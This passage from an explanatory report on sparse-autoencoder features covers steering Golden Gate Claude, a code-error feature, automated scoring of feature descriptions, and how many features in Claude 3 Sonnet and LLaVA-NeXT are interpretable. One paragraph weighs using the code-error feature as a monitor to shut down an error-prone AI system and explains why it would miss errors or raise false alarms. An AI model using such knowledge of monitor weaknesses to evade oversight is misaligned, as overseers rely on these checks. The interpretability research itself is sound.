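In the same week, Anthropic let the public talk to a steered version of the model for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, when asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it would write about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic changed only the model's internal activations, without telling it to play a part or training it further.

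The steering result is good evidence that the direction's effect on later layers has something to do with the bridge. The researchers based their description only on inputs that activate the feature, then steered in contexts where it was inactive. If the description had been badly wrong, the output would probably have been about something else.

The team also compared features with directions found by a simpler method, subtracting the model's average activity on a few texts without a concept from its average activity on a few texts with it. In seven cases where steering with a feature had worked, the simpler direction worked about as well in two and failed in five. The comparison favours features because the team started from cases where they had worked. The team noted that the simpler method might do better with more examples.

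Steering at 10 times the maximum cannot show what the feature does at its normal strength, partly because it also magnifies any overlap with other directions. Suppose the bridge feature's direction has a dot product of 0.05 with another feature's direction, and the bridge feature's highest natural activation is 10. That activation adds 0.5 along the other direction, which may be too little to matter. Steering at 100 adds 5, which could match the other feature's normal activation. According to Anthropic, the features closest to the bridge feature include ones for Alcatraz, the 1906 earthquake and Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*, so some of the steered model's behaviour may come from directions like these.

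Switching the feature off in ordinary text about the bridge would test its normal role more directly. Bricken and colleagues ran this kind of test on their Arabic feature, but Templeton and colleagues do not report one for the bridge feature.

Steering can also seem to confirm a description that is wrong. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, tried to reproduce the main results with public autoencoders for Meta's model Llama 3.1 8B. One feature, automatically described as "mentions of coffee and related terms", did well and responded to English, German and Japanese text. The researchers wrote sentences to match each of the four rubric scores, and the feature's activation rose with the score. Steering it upwards changed the favourite drink the model named from cocktails to coffee, and steering it downwards removed coffee from a sentence that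 called for it.

A feature in a later layer had nearly the same description, "references to coffee", but fired on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues steered it strongly downwards in a sentence about a funeral, the model avoided "coffin" and used words such as "casket". If they had checked only whether steering downwards made the model avoid coffee, they might have concluded the description was correct. They present these as examples and do not estimate how common such mistakes are.

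Ronge and colleagues also found that steering depended heavily on the feature, the layer and the strength. It worked best in the middle layers, often made output chaotic in early ones, and had little effect in late ones. Bhalla (2024) calls Golden Gate Claude a compelling qualitative demonstration, but considers the link between interpretation and intervention tenuous in practice.

Anthropic later tested steered models on standard benchmarks of general knowledge and social bias. Ronge and colleagues recount that steering 29 features at strengths between −5 and 5 did not significantly reduce the models' knowledge scores, but they point out that this would also happen if the features had hardly any effect. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reported that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. This suggests that a feature can activate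 in a clear pattern and still be of little use for steering.

### A feature for errors in code

The same study contains a more abstract example, which Templeton and colleagues tested by steering in both directions. They first noticed feature 1M/1013764, from the smallest dictionary, because it fired on a misspelled variable name ("rihgt" instead of "right") in a short Python program. It also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, but not on "rihgt" in an English sentence, so it was neither specific to Python nor a general detector of misspellings. Other code that activated it included division by zero, invalid inputs to functions, and attempts to add text to a number. The team concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code, though probably not all of them.

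These tests are more informative than a list of top examples, because each one could have ruled out a simpler explanation. The steering experiments were similarly varied:

| Program | Feature's activation set to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 times its maximum | The model invented an error message |
| Contains the misspelling | −5 times its maximum | The model gave the output that the correct program would have produced |
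| Contains the misspelling, with a prompt for a new line of code | −5 times its maximum | The model rewrote the program without the mistake |

Raising and lowering the feature had opposite effects, which makes it harder to argue that steering merely disrupted the model. But the negative values are no more natural than the large positive ones, because the encoder never produces an activation below zero. Setting the feature to −5 times its maximum therefore pushes the model in the opposite direction instead of just switching the feature off. The team also found that the rewriting of the program depended on details of the prompt.

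The dispute over weak activations applies here too, and matters more in practice. The LessWrong post considers using the feature to shut down an AI system that makes too many coding errors. It argues that this would cause too many false alarms because the feature fires on many things that are not errors, and that a higher threshold would miss some real errors.

Templeton and colleagues report no responses to images for this feature, but they do for two related ones. A feature for insecure code also responded to images of people bypassing security measures, and one for backdoors in code responded to images of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. These images have much less in common with computer code than a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge has with its name. If the features respond similarly beyond hand-picked images, that would be stronger evidence than the bridge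 feature provides that a feature can represent an abstract idea across text and images.

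## How language models describe features and score the descriptions

Someone who spent a minute on each of the 34 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet's largest dictionary would need about 65 years without a break. Researchers therefore use automated interpretability to estimate how many features are clean. One language model writes a description of each feature, and another model, or a second copy of the same one, uses the description to predict when the feature activates. The resulting score depends on both the feature and its description, so a feature can score badly because it has no clear meaning or because the first model failed to identify its meaning.

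### Predicting the activation on every token

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 describe the neurons of a much smaller model, GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, summarise the procedure, which has four steps:

1. Run 50,000 excerpts of text through GPT-2 XL and pick the 20 that activate the neuron most.
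2. Show these to GPT-4, along with the neuron's activations, and ask for a short description.
3. Give only the description to a second copy of GPT-4 and ask it to predict the neuron's activation on every token of some test excerpts.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions unrelated to the real activations score about 0.

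Simulation scoring measures how well the activations predicted from a description correlate with the real ones. Suppose a neuron fires on "stop" only after "don't", but its description is "the word 'stop'". For "Don't stop at the bus stop", counting each word as a token, the real activations might be (0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0) and the predicted ones (0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 8), which gives a correlation of 0.63. But if every "stop" in the test excerpts follows "don't", the same description scores a perfect 1. Leo Gao, who found a real "don't stop" neuron during the project, was the first to notice that GPT-4's descriptions were too broad.

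Most neurons scored badly, though more than 1,000 of the 307,200 had a description that scored at least 0.8, according to OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. OpenAI adds that most of those neurons were not very interesting. Atkinson and Feucht recount that the average score in layer 10 was only 0.147. The researchers then searched that layer for directions that GPT-4 could describe well, repeatedly adjusting each direction to raise its score. These directions scored 0.718 on average. The higher average suggests that single neurons are poor units to describe, although the search selected for high scores.

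Even the best scores were misleading. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons they counted with scores of at least 0.8. For each neuron, they had a language model write sentences containing words that fit the description. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had the model judge whether those passages fit the description.

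On average, only 64% of the test sentences that fit a neuron's description activated the neuron, and only 50% of those that activated it fit the description. These percentages are called sensitivity and specificity here. One neuron, described as responding to days of the week, fired on a sentence about Wednesday but not on one about Thursday. It also fired on a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

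Huang and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the choice of test excerpts. The original score used ten excerpts per neuron, five that activated it strongly and five drawn at random. Suppose the description is "the years 2000 and 2001" but the neuron responds only to 2000. The test can reveal the mistake only if one of the random excerpts mentions 2001. If one excerpt in 1,000 mentions it, the chance that any of the five does is about 0.5%.

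### Sorting passages instead

A feature is inactive on almost all text, so predicting whether it activates captures most of its behaviour. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) therefore treats a description as a classifier that should separate passages that activate the feature from passages that don't. EleutherAI, the research group where most of the team works, released the whole procedure as open-source software.

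They first recorded where each feature fired in 10 million tokens of web text. For each feature, they gave 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed, to Meta's model Llama 3.1 70B and asked it for a short description. They then scored the description on other passages. In the detection test, the scoring model reads the description and five passages at a time, and predicts which passages activate the feature. The test used 100 activating passages per feature, ten from each tenth of its activations from weakest to strongest, and 100 passages that did not activate it.

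A smaller test uses 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 that do not. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of activating passages that the scorer flags and the share of non-activating passages that it does not flag.

| Description | Activating passages flagged | Silent passages flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 | (80% + 90%) / 2 = 85% |
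| Vague | 49 of 50 | 40 of 50 | (98% + 20%) / 2 = 59% |

A test with only activating passages would prefer the vague description, by 98% to 80%. Guessing at random scores 50%.

Fuzzing applies the same idea to single tokens. The scorer receives passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks match the description. In an early version that EleutherAI described in July 2024, each feature had 50 correctly marked passages and 20 with marks on randomly chosen tokens where the feature was inactive. The scorer missed most of the wrongly marked passages.

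Both tests are much cheaper than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimate that detection costs $588 per 100,000 features with Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer, compared with $3,600 to $18,700 for simulation. They had people rate how well 81 descriptions fit about 700 passages. The rank correlation between test scores and these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

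The median scores were far higher for features than for neurons:

| What the model described | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Features of Gemma 2 9B, dictionary of 131,000 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Features of Gemma 2 9B, dictionary of 16,000 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Neurons of Gemma 2 9B | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Features of Llama 3.1 8B, dictionary of 262,000 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Neurons of Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.53 |
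| Descriptions assigned to features at random | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The neuron rows include only the 32 most active neurons on each token. This makes the neurons sparser, and in Paulo and colleagues' tests it also made them easier to describe.

The spread of scores is a better guide to typical features than the median. In the larger Gemma dictionary, a quarter of the features had detection scores below 0.63, not far above guessing, and a quarter scored above 0.85. About 15% of that dictionary's features never fired on the 10 million tokens, so they could not be described.

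Better descriptions would probably not raise these scores much, at least with this method. When a person described 100 of the features, the median detection score was still 0.74. But some features score low because the descriptions cover when a feature fires rather than what it does to the output. One Gemma feature, with a detection score of 0.6, makes the model produce words about reputation, but no simple pattern in the preceding text explains when it fires. Paulo and colleagues built a separate test for such features. They steer the feature and check whether a description of its effect fits the resulting text. On average, features with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than features with high ones.

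A feature's description can score well on one test and poorly on another because the tests measure different things. One feature, described as responding to verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. The scorer could tell that "is needed" was a plausible phrase to mark, but could not tell which passages would activate the feature, because such verbs are very common. Another feature, for web addresses containing query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The scorer easily recognised a marked address but had trouble predicting which parts of it would activate the feature.

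### Descriptions that are too narrow or too broad

Describing a feature from its strongest examples tends to make the description too narrow. From the top examples of one Gemma feature, the model wrote that the feature represented a buffer, something that separates or protects. Examples from the whole range of strengths also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, so this feature seems to respond partly to spelling. A broader description based on these examples raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93.

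Sampling more widely can also hide a pattern. For another feature, the top examples led to a description about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89. A random sample led to a vague description about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 0.54. Over the whole test set, median detection scores were similar, at 0.72 with top examples and 0.74 with random ones. Descriptions from top examples did worst on weak activations, the same part of the range that people disputed for the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

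Broad descriptions are a problem mainly because a test may not expose them. In detection, the passages that don't activate the feature are usually random text. If a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but the test will rarely show this because few random passages contain the word. Exposing the mistake takes hard negatives, which are passages that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. EleutherAI tried to find some by taking passages that activate features with similar directions, but its method did not properly account for features that fire together.

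*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a critical survey of 138 studies up to October 2026, grades the evidence for a feature's description. A label based only on selected activating examples is weak evidence. Correct predictions on unseen passages, including ones that don't activate the feature, are moderate evidence. Stronger evidence requires hard negatives and a check that the description distinguishes the feature from similar ones. The survey cites recent work in which descriptions predicted a feature's activations but also fit unrelated features. An ordinary detection score counts as moderate evidence on this scale, so the features that pass such a test have plausible descriptions, some of which will be too broad.

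### Descriptions and scores that change with the sample

A description can also depend on which texts the researchers use. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied Google's language model BERT, which turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and looked at the sentences that activated it most in each of four collections of text. In a collection of questions from the website Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates of historical events. In novels, they described people pulling objects out of pockets and bags.

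Two people judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set held top examples or random sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, but also in 82% of the sets for randomly chosen directions, compared with 14% of the sets of random sentences. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

The illusion arises because BERT places similar sentences close together and each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close to each other and have something in common, so a clear pattern among them is weak evidence that the direction means anything. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several collections.

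Their neurons have a value for every sentence, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features are usually inactive, so the same problem may be milder for features. Paulo and colleagues found that features scored about as well on one large collection of web text as on another, with median detection scores of 0.74 and 0.76. But two collections can give similar scores and still produce different descriptions.

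The scores of individual features are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored the same features of two language models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. When only the sample of activating passages changed, lasting differences between features accounted for 18% of the variation in detection scores in one model and 7% in the other, and for essentially none of the variation in simulation scores. The ten best-scoring features on one sample were hardly more likely than random features to be among the ten best on another. Rewording the description affected both scores much less.

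The averages were steadier, with the smaller model's mean detection score staying between 0.655 and 0.688 across four kinds of text, including Wikipedia and computer code. An average over many features can therefore be informative even when the individual scores are not. The share of features above a cut-off is less reliable, because noise alone can push features over it. If every feature has a true score of 0.75 and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 16% of features will score above 0.85 in every run, but a different 16% each time.

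van der Ben and colleagues also found that choices such as the text, the sample and the describing model together affected scores more than the type of sparse autoencoder did. They tested at most 267 features per condition and used a single scoring model, so the exact proportions may not hold elsewhere. Still, a small difference between two papers' scores could easily come from their methods. They ask researchers to report the text collection, the sampling method, the number of draws, the describing model and at least one measure of stability.

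### Measuring sensitivity

A feature can have a high detection score but very low sensitivity. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in 1,000, and its description fits 80% of those passages and 10% of the others, which gives the balanced accuracy of 85% in the example above. In a million passages, the description fits 800 in which the feature is active and 99,900 in which it is silent, so the feature fires on fewer than 1% of the passages that fit its description. Sensitivity could be low even if the description fit none of 50 random silent passages, because it could still fit as many as 6% of all silent passages.

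The alternative is to generate new text about the concept and see whether it activates the feature. EleutherAI tried this with 300 features of GPT-2. A model read each description and wrote ten passages to match it. For a significant fraction of the descriptions, these passages did not activate the feature. This could mean that the feature was insensitive, that the description left out something important, or that the model wrote poor examples.

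Tian and colleagues ruled out the description as a cause by generating new passages without it. For each feature, they gave a model 15 passages that activated the feature, including the ten that activated it most strongly, and had the model write ten new ones. In early trials, adding a description made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because many descriptions were too general.

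Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of about 65,000 features for Gemma 2 2B, and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. It also fell as dictionary size increased for all seven types of sparse autoencoder tested in smaller dictionaries. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature doesn't activate because a narrower one does. For example, a feature for algebra may activate in place of one for mathematics. The true averages could be lower, because the filters for rare and context-dependent features removed 51% of features even in the smaller Gemma dictionaries.

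Sensitivity correlated only weakly (0.24) with the automated interpretability score. Tian and colleagues inspected some features with high sensitivity but low interpretability scores, and most looked interpretable. Automated scores can therefore be low for interpretable features, as well as high for insensitive ones.

These averages come from testing features on close imitations of passages that had already activated them. Anthropic tested Claude 3 Sonnet's features on any text about a named subject, and features for subjects such as neuroscience mostly failed to fire on relevant passages. The averages look much better than Anthropic's results, but a feature can respond reliably to text like its own examples and still miss most text about the subject it is named after.

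## The millions of other features in Claude 3 Sonnet

The Golden Gate Bridge feature is one of about 39 million features in the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. They say the few features they measured closely are not meant to represent the rest. They leave stronger claims, "such as most features being interpretable", to a later part of the study, which compares random features with random neurons.

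### Random samples of features and neurons

The team first checked whether the autoencoder had merely rediscovered the model's neurons. They compared the activations of a random subset of features from the smallest dictionary with those of every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of these features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

They then compared how interpretable features and neurons are:

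| Test | Random sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers inspected examples by hand | 50 features and 50 neurons | The neurons were significantly less interpretable, and typically fired in several unrelated contexts |
| Claude 3 Opus described each unit and predicted its activations on new text | 100 features and 100 neurons | The features were significantly more interpretable on average |
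| A model scored activations on the 0-to-3 scale used for the bridge feature | Features, and neurons from the previous layer | The features were significantly more specific |

We can't tell from a difference between averages whether most features are interpretable. If 40 of 100 features and 10 of 100 neurons passed some test, the features would do better, but most would still fail. Templeton and colleagues do not state what share of features is interpretable, either where they describe these samples or in their section on limitations. They plot the automated scores as histograms and set no cut-off for counting a feature as interpretable.

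"Scaling Monosemanticity" doesn't report what share of the features are multimodal either. It says that "many" features respond to the same concept in text and images, but its images were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how common such features are.

Even a stated count would have given only a rough estimate for the whole dictionary. If 70 of 100 random features passed a test, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 60% to 78%. For 35 of 50, it would run from about 56% to 81%. Narrowing the interval to three percentage points on either side would take about 900 features. The size of the dictionary hardly matters, since a random sample of 100 gives nearly the same precision for 12 million features as for 100,000.

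Small samples are even less useful for rare properties. If none of 100 random features responded to images, the true share could still be as high as 3%. In the largest dictionary, 3% would be about 360,000 of the 12 million features that ever fire.

### Human ratings in a one-layer model

An earlier study by the same group came closer to an answer, though for a far smaller model. Bricken and colleagues trained a dictionary of 4,096 features on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, then rated randomly chosen features and neurons without knowing which were which.

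To avoid looking only at the strongest examples, the team divided each unit's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. Jermyn formed an interpretation from these examples and from the tokens that the unit made more likely. A perfect score of 14 consisted of:

- 3 points for confidence in the interpretation
- 5 points for how well the strongly activating tokens fitted it
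- 3 points for how well the unit's effects on the next token fitted it
- 3 points for how specific the interpretation was

Jermyn rated 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about it. The median feature interval scored 12. Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, though they call this judgement very subjective.

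An automated test supported the same conclusion. Claude read a description of a feature or neuron and judged which tokens that feature or neuron should make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The human ratings are the best evidence from this group that a typical feature is clean, but they have several weaknesses. The only rater was a member of the team. Intervals from the same feature are not independent, so the effective sample is smaller than 412. Equal intervals also give strong activations much more weight than they have in ordinary text.

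The team also left out 460 features (11%) before sampling. Of these, 168 never fired on 100 million examples, and 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. The researchers had the informal impression that almost none of the very rare features were interpretable, while almost all of the others were.

In some dictionaries, such rare features make up a much larger share. Neel Nanda, an outside researcher who replicated the work on another one-layer model, found a significant fraction of features interpretable. But more than half fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and almost all of these rare features had nearly the same encoder weights. On one input, 95% of the rare features fired at once, but Nanda could not work out what they had in common.

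### Concepts that have no feature

A dictionary could also consist entirely of clean features and still leave out much of what the model knows. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary.

To look for a concept's feature, they gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features most active on the last token. The model then described each feature, and a person judged whether the concept was the most important part of the description. A feature for physicists of the mid-20th century would not count, but one for such physicists, "especially Richard Feynman", barely would. The search could miss a feature that ranked sixth or had too broad a description, so the 60% may be somewhat low.

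Shi and colleagues report a similar gap in a model trained on records of chess games, where researchers know the state of the board exactly. Simple classifiers trained on the model's activity scored 0.98 out of 1 at identifying properties of the board. Single features from the best dictionaries scored only 0.48. The same dictionaries scored 0.85 when several features could contribute to identifying each property.

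Whether a concept has its own feature depends largely on how often the concept occurs. Templeton and colleagues tested this on chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables, with 100 to 200 examples of each. They used concepts with one-word names and counted how often each name appeared in text resembling the autoencoder's training data. The count is less reliable for names like "lead", which have other meanings.

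In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live features, meaning those that are not dead:

| Features trained | Dead | Live features | Concept with an even chance of a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.0 million | Slightly rarer than one token in 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | Slightly rarer than one token in 2.7 million |
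| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | Slightly rarer than one token in 12 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones, so the rarest concepts it has features for are only about 11 times rarer than the smallest dictionary's.

Templeton and colleagues suggest that this pattern may be related to Zipf's law, which says that in many collections, the nth most common item is about n times rarer than the most common one. If a dictionary learned only the N most common concepts, the rarest of them would have a frequency proportional to 1/N. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live features to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

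The team thinks it is probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. Unless the methods improve, finding them all in every layer would take much more computation than training Claude 3 Sonnet did.

A concept without its own feature may still be present in the activations. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which two features could specify together, one for large cities that are not capitals and one for places in New York state. So the 40% of boroughs without their own feature may also be in the reconstruction, though no single feature identifies them.

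### How one feature becomes eleven

Some of the extra features in a larger dictionary divide up a concept that a smaller dictionary covers with one feature, which Templeton and colleagues call feature splitting. In the smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, they found one feature for San Francisco. The middle dictionary had two more specific features in its place, and the largest had eleven. Other extra features cover new concepts. For example, the two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake features with no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

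Bricken and colleagues had already seen splitting in their one-layer model. Their dictionary of 512 features had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as a string of letters, digits and symbols. The dictionary of 4,096 had three, and larger ones had many more. One of their larger dictionaries had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the", each in a different context, such as mathematical writing.

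Splitting can raise the share of interpretable features without adding any concepts. Suppose a small dictionary has one interpretable feature, for San Francisco, and one uninterpretable feature. If the San Francisco feature splits into eleven interpretable ones, the interpretable share rises from 50% to 92% (11 of 12), but the dictionary still covers only San Francisco.

It can also lower the share, because narrow features are harder to recognise. Of the three base64 features, one fired mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers noticed that it tended to fire on base64 strings that decode to ordinary text. A hurried rater, or a language model asked for a short description, could easily have marked this third feature uninterpretable.

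Ronge and colleagues raise a related problem. Nothing in the training method limits how similar two features can be, so several features may each be interpretable without being clearly distinct from one another. They would all still pass a test that scores one feature at a time.

### What to count

The share of interpretable features also depends on whether dead features count. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of live features were interpretable in each dictionary. Interpretable features would then make up 69% of all features trained in the smallest dictionary, where hardly any are dead, about 46% in the middle one, and about 25% in the largest. Their number would still grow from about 0.7 million in the smallest dictionary to 8 million in the largest.

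Dead features contribute nothing to the reconstruction, so for most purposes it makes sense to leave them out. Including them helps measure how efficiently training used the available capacity. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce their number.

Some of the features counted as dead may be live but extremely rare. A feature that fires on average once in 12 million tokens has about a 43% chance of never firing in the team's test sample of 10 million tokens. There are probably few of these, since most features also fire weakly on related text.

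Someone who wants to understand what the model is doing with a particular sentence also needs to know what share of the features active on that sentence are clean. On an average token, fewer than 300 features are active, which is less than one in 40,000 of the live features in the largest dictionary. Most of them are features that fire often. In a hypothetical dictionary with 700 clean features that each fire once in 10,000 tokens and 300 unclear ones that each fire once in 100, 70% of the features are clean, but they account for only about 2% of the activations.

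The features active on a sentence also differ greatly in how much they affect the output. Templeton and colleagues asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They then switched off each active feature in turn and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. However, the Lakers feature ranked only 70th by strength of activation, and the California feature 97th.

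This example is encouraging because the few features that mattered most were easy to interpret, but the researchers call it somewhat cherry-picked. For some other prompts, the most influential features mainly reflected the words of the prompt or answer, and revealed no interesting intermediate steps. The researchers do not report how often the most influential features on a random prompt are interpretable, which may be the most useful figure for anyone trying to explain a model's behaviour.

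### The activity that no feature explains

All of these shares leave out the part of the model's activity that the features fail to rebuild. Templeton and colleagues report that each dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance, a measure of how far the activity vectors spread around their average. Up to 35% of the variance may therefore remain unexplained, even if every live feature is perfectly clean.

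Bricken and colleagues measured the loss by its effect on the model's predictions. When they replaced the activity of their small model's layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the improvement that the layer normally makes to its predictions. With 131,072 features and a weaker sparsity penalty, it kept 94.5%. They warn that such figures can mislead, because each further gain may need many more features than the last.

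The percentage of variance explained can overstate how well a dictionary reconstructs a model's activations if much of the variance lies along one direction. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that a few extremely large values in several open models concentrate up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. Their dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

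Delisle and Tan did not test Claude 3 Sonnet. Its dictionary explained 65% of the variance, which seems too low for a single direction to have held 99% of it, since rebuilding that direction alone would have brought the figure near 99%. A milder imbalance is possible. If one direction held half of the variance and the dictionary rebuilt it perfectly, an overall figure of 65% would mean that the dictionary explained only 30% of the rest.

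An autoencoder can also explain much of the variance in its data without finding the right directions. Shi and colleagues describe a test with artificial data built from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Two common types of autoencoder, each with 3,200 features, explained about 67% of the variance, but only three of the known directions closely matched a feature. When some directions occurred much more often than others, 7% to 9% had a match, almost all of them among the most frequent. However, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the directions in the first version of the test.

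Some of the unexplained activity probably consists of features that a larger dictionary would find. To estimate how much, *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the error vector, which is the model's activity minus the autoencoder's reconstruction. The study used public dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and looked for the linear function of the original activity that best predicted the error.

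This function predicted about half of the error, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% across dictionaries. The predictable part shrank as dictionaries grew, which suggests that it contains features the smaller ones had not learned. In the middle layers, the rest stayed roughly constant if the number of active features per token did not change. Larger dictionaries also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

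Engels and colleagues then trained a new autoencoder on each half of the error from one dictionary. The autoencoder trained on the unpredictable half left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other. Its features also scored about five percentage points lower on automated interpretability. These differences are small, so the two halves may not be as distinct as the scaling results suggest. Both halves of the error affected the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size, so the unpredictable half is not simply noise that the model ignores.

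*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared autoencoders trained only on clinical text with general ones for Gemma 2 9B. The specialised autoencoders had a smaller reconstruction error, and less of that error was linearly predictable. This fits the idea that general dictionaries are too small to include all the specialised features. Similarly, the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet lacks features for some London boroughs.

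If Claude 3 Sonnet resembles these open models, a larger dictionary would supply many of the missing concepts but still leave part of the activity unexplained. Engels and colleagues suspect that this part does not consist of sparse linear features. If so, adding more features would not be enough to capture it, even if the new ones were interpretable.

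## Counting text, image and multimodal features in LLaVA-NeXT

Anthropic has not published a count of the features in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to images, and outside researchers cannot run the sparse autoencoders trained on it. LLaVA-NeXT-8B is an open model in which image and text tokens pass through the same layers. In *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (2024), Zhang, Shen and colleagues trained a TopK sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features on the model's 25th layer and released it. They had a larger model describe the first 5,000 features using images. A second group later described the same 5,000 using both images and text, and counted how many were multimodal.

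Unlike Anthropic's dictionaries, this one was trained on images as well as text. The data were the roughly 779,000 samples, mostly pictures with questions and answers, that LLaVA-NeXT's developers had used to fine-tune the model. The dictionary can have 256 features active on each token. Zhang and colleagues also tried twice as many features, but the loss did not fall.

### Describing features from images

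The procedure adapts automated interpretability to pictures:

1. Run 46,684 images through the model and record each feature's activation on each of an image's 576 patches.
2. Average the activation over the patches, and pick the five images with the highest average for each feature.
3. Black out the patches where the feature is inactive.
4. Show the five masked images to LLaVA-OV-72B, a related model with 72 billion parameters, and ask what the visible parts have in common.

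To check a description, a small language model first shortens it to a label such as "railway tracks". Segmentation software then outlines everything in the five images that fits the label. The score is the overlap between the outlined area and the area where the feature is active, divided by the total area the two cover together, so a perfect match scores 1. In the examples Zhang and colleagues print, a feature for railway tracks scores 0.69, one for bird wings 0.38, and one for written words or phrases 0.10.

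A feature can score low even when its description is correct. If railway tracks cover 100 patches of an image and a feature fires on 20 of them and nowhere else, the overlap is 20 out of 100, or 0.20, although every active patch shows tracks. If the tracks cover only 20 patches, a feature that fires on those and 80 others also scores 0.20, although it is not specific to tracks.

### How well the descriptions fit

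The average overlap was 0.20, compared with 0.005 for randomly chosen images. Zhang and colleagues also asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and human experts whether descriptions were consistent with the active areas. GPT-4o judged 600 cases, 100 from each of six categories. Two experts checked each of 60 cases, ten per category.

| Category | Overlap | GPT-4o agreed | People agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
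| Part of an object | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Texture | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Scene | 0.20 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Object | 0.19 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Colour | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| All | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

People were stricter than GPT-4o overall, particularly about colours and parts of objects. With only 60 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the human figure runs from about 63% to 84%, and ten cases per category are too few for a reliable estimate of any one category. Each category contributed the same number of cases, so the 0.75 weights the categories equally. The average over features would differ if, for instance, most features stood for objects.

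Random images are an easy baseline to beat. The average feature is active on only about one patch per image (576 × 256 / 131,072 ≈ 1.1), so on a random image the outlined area usually has almost nothing to overlap with. A baseline that kept the same five images but used another feature's description would be harder to beat.

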